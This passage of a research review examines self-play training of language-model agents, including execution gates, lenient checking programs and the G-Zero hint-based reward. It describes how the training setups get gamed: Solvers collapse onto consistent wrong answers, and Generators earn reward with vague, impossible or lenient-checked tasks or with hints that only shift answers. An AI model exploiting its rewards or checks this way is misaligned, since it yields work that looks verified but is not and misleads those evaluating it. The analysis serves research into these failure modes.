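The gate made a much bigger difference than the choice of reward. When the Solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, it learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, its attempts agreed almost perfectly and nearly all were wrong. Ambiguous tasks are ideal for this strategy because the Solver can settle on any answer and still earn the full reward.

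Rewarding correct answers didn't help without the gate. The Generator filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, which the Solver couldn't predict. Like vague requests, these programs have no single correct answer that the Solver could work out.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate determines whether self-play is stable, but their second experiment slightly narrows that conclusion. It used a small artificial language in which every program has exactly one output. Without the gate, Solvers rewarded for correct answers ended at 0.50 and 0.58, close to their starting accuracy of 0.53, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 0.38 and 0.18. Rewarding correct answers can therefore prevent a collapse when tasks can't be ambiguous, but only Solvers trained with the gate clearly improved, reaching 0.60 to 0.63. The Python Generator also earned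 its highest reward for impossible tasks, whereas Tool-R0's Generator did not.

If a language model acted as the gate, it would let some bad tasks through. Pu and colleagues imitated this by admitting a random share of the programs that had failed the check, in runs where neither role's reward used the true output:

| Bad programs admitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
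| 40% | 0.004 |

The admitted share is the gate's false-positive rate. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 33% of the flawed maths questions and Qwen2.5-1.5B accepted 49%. The second figure is above the level at which training collapsed here. The threshold could easily be different in Tool-R0, since it must depend on the rewards and on how many bad tasks the Generator writes. A judge could also do more damage than admitting the same share of bad tasks at random, because the Generator can learn to write a kind of bad task that the judge consistently accepts, whereas random errors give it nothing to learn.

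The damage may not show up in benchmark averages at first. With 40% of bad programs admitted, the average over a mix of tests was 0.329, slightly above the starting value of 0.313, even though accuracy on the trained task had fallen to almost zero. There was an earlier warning sign with 5% of bad programs admitted, when the gap between the Solver's agreement and its accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44.

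The strict gate had a cost. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the Generator's programs entered the pool, and learning eventually stalled. Pu and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of programs of the right difficulty, and loosening the gate didn't help. When they began admitting 5% of the bad programs after 150 steps, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. (Some of this difference may be chance, because a 5% leak from the start did almost no harm.)

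Tool-R0 can't use this gate as it stands, because its Generator makes up the functions, so there is nothing to run. Real functions would solve only part of the problem, because a call can run without being what the request asked for. For example, a forecast call for Lisbon on 12 May would run even if the request were "anything I should know?", which doesn't ask for a forecast.

### Tests written with the task

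*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhou) used tools that actually run, including ones for browsing web pages and for looking up and changing customers' orders. The Generator, Llama-3.1-8B, first tries out the tools. It then writes an instruction, a program that checks whether the instruction was carried out, an example solution and three examples of failure. The software keeps the task only if the solution passes the check and none of the three failures does.

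| Requirements | Tasks that pass |
|---|---|
| The checking program runs | 47.7% |
| The example solution also passes it | 9.5% |
| The three failures also fail it | 5.2% |

One of the researchers then read 50 attempts at the tasks from each version. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the number of failed attempts that were marked as successes. Some checking programs were so lenient that an attempt passed even if it did nothing. These programs were uncommon at first, but any solution passes a lenient check, so the filter kept them and removed many stricter ones. This is the same selection effect as in the invented example at the start of this section, but caused by a program instead of a language model. With the failure examples added, the sample contained none of these false successes.

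The remaining problem was vague instructions. One surviving task reads "Help me return one of my latest orders" without specifying which. The checking program accepts only one particular order, and the example solution returns that order, so the task passes every test. Zhou, Levine and colleagues leave this problem open.

Training on the tasks raised the model's average success rate over four environments from 12.0% to 23.5%. An older method, in which the same model judged success, reached 12.9%. That method also wrote its tasks without trying the tools first, so the executable checks may not explain the whole difference. However, when a stronger model supplied the example attempts and training used all of them, successful or not, the two methods scored much closer together, at 32.2% and 30.1%. So the checks probably mattered when the model was learning from its own attempts.

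They require a lot of computation, however. At a pass rate of 5.2%, getting 800 tasks requires about 15,000 candidates. On eight A100 processors, writing the tasks took 8 hours for each of the two simpler environments and 32 hours for each of the two customer-service ones. Collecting attempts took another 24 hours per environment, while training took only 3.

The Generator in this experiment was also fixed. If it earned a reward for every task that passed, it could learn to write lenient checks and failure examples so obvious that even those checks would reject them. *VerifierBench (2026)*, a benchmark for models that write such checks, tests the checks on cases of success and failure that the model never sees. A self-play system could similarly have a separate model write the failure examples.

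Other systems use parts of this method. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) gives each task a program that confirms the task can be done and later computes the reward. In *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a model explores an environment and then writes tasks based on what it did there. The system runs each task's reference solution to remove impossible tasks, and a language model later judges attempts by comparing them with that solution. This gives the judge something concrete to check against, but if the instruction was vague, the judge will mark down reasonable attempts that interpreted it differently.

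### Measuring diversity across a batch

How well a batch-wide check finds templated sets depends on how it measures similarity. *G-Zero*, whose penalty is almost the same as R-Zero's, counts two questions as near-copies when their BLEU similarity is above 0.5. This catches "Will it rain in Lisbon on 12 May?" and "Will it rain in Oslo on 12 May?", which score about 0.60 by the standard formula. But if the second question is about Oslo on 3 June, the score falls to about 0.33 and the two count as different. A Generator could therefore keep using one template if it changed enough details.

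Zhai and colleagues' software first discards new tasks that share too many words with existing ones, then uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to steer the Generator away from tasks with a similar meaning. Embeddings would probably place the two rain questions close together whatever the date. They might also make "Will it rain in Lisbon?" and "How hot will it get in Lisbon?" look like near-duplicates, although the two could need different functions.

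Both checks take little compute, because a batch of 100 questions has only 4,950 pairs and comparing their words doesn't require a language model. But a diverse batch can still be full of bad tasks. For example, 100 vague requests on 100 different subjects would easily pass both checks.

The size of the penalty relative to the main reward also matters. In *G-Zero*, the main reward averaged only about 0.05 among the questions kept for training, and a group of near-copies making up 5% of the batch would lose about the same amount. R-Zero subtracts a similar penalty from a reward that can reach 1, so the same group would lose proportionally much less.

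### Replacing the judge's score

*G-Zero* does without a judge in training. Its Generator writes a question and a hint. The Solver answers without the hint, and the software measures how much less likely that answer becomes when the hint is added to the prompt. (The paper calls the Solver the "Generator" and the task writer the "Proposer".) For an answer of *T* tokens, the reward is

```
delta = (1/T) x sum over tokens of
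        [ log P(token | question) - log P(token | question, hint) ]
```

where each probability also takes into account the tokens before it. A delta of 0.05 means that the hint lowers the probability of each token by about 5% on average. If the question is easy, or the hint tells the Solver nothing new, the answer should stay about as likely and the reward will be near zero. Averaging over tokens stops the Generator from earning more just by causing longer answers, and hints over 200 characters lose 0.03 for every extra 100.

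The Solver then trains to prefer the answer it gave with the hint to the one it gave without it. For this step, the software keeps only the half of the pairs with the lowest deltas, partly because a hint with a very high delta may contain the answer.

Two rounds of *G-Zero* raised the average over seven measures modestly, from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero lowered both averages, to 32.59 and 40.89, although it did better than *G-Zero* on competition maths with the Qwen model. Keeping the lower half of the pairs gave an average of 34.96 after the first round, compared with 34.65 for all of them and 34.04 for the upper half. These differences are too small to show much about the filter.

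The method takes little compute because it requires only one answer and two calculations of that answer's probability. But delta measures whether the hint changes the answer, not whether it improves it. For example, a hint to reply in French would make an English answer very unlikely and so earn the Generator a high reward. The filter would probably remove such an extreme pair from the Solver's training, but only after the Generator had received the reward.

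The Generator can exploit this more naturally by asking a vague question. For example, it could pair "I'm in Lisbon on 12 May, anything I should know?" with the hint "The user wants to know about air quality." The hint would change the answer a great deal because it supplies what the question left out. Delta scores this hint the same way as one that supplies knowledge the Solver lacked, so it may reward the Generator for moving a necessary detail from the question into the hint.

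*G-Zero* does not compare its system with a version that uses a judge, so it is unclear whether replacing the judge caused any of the improvement.
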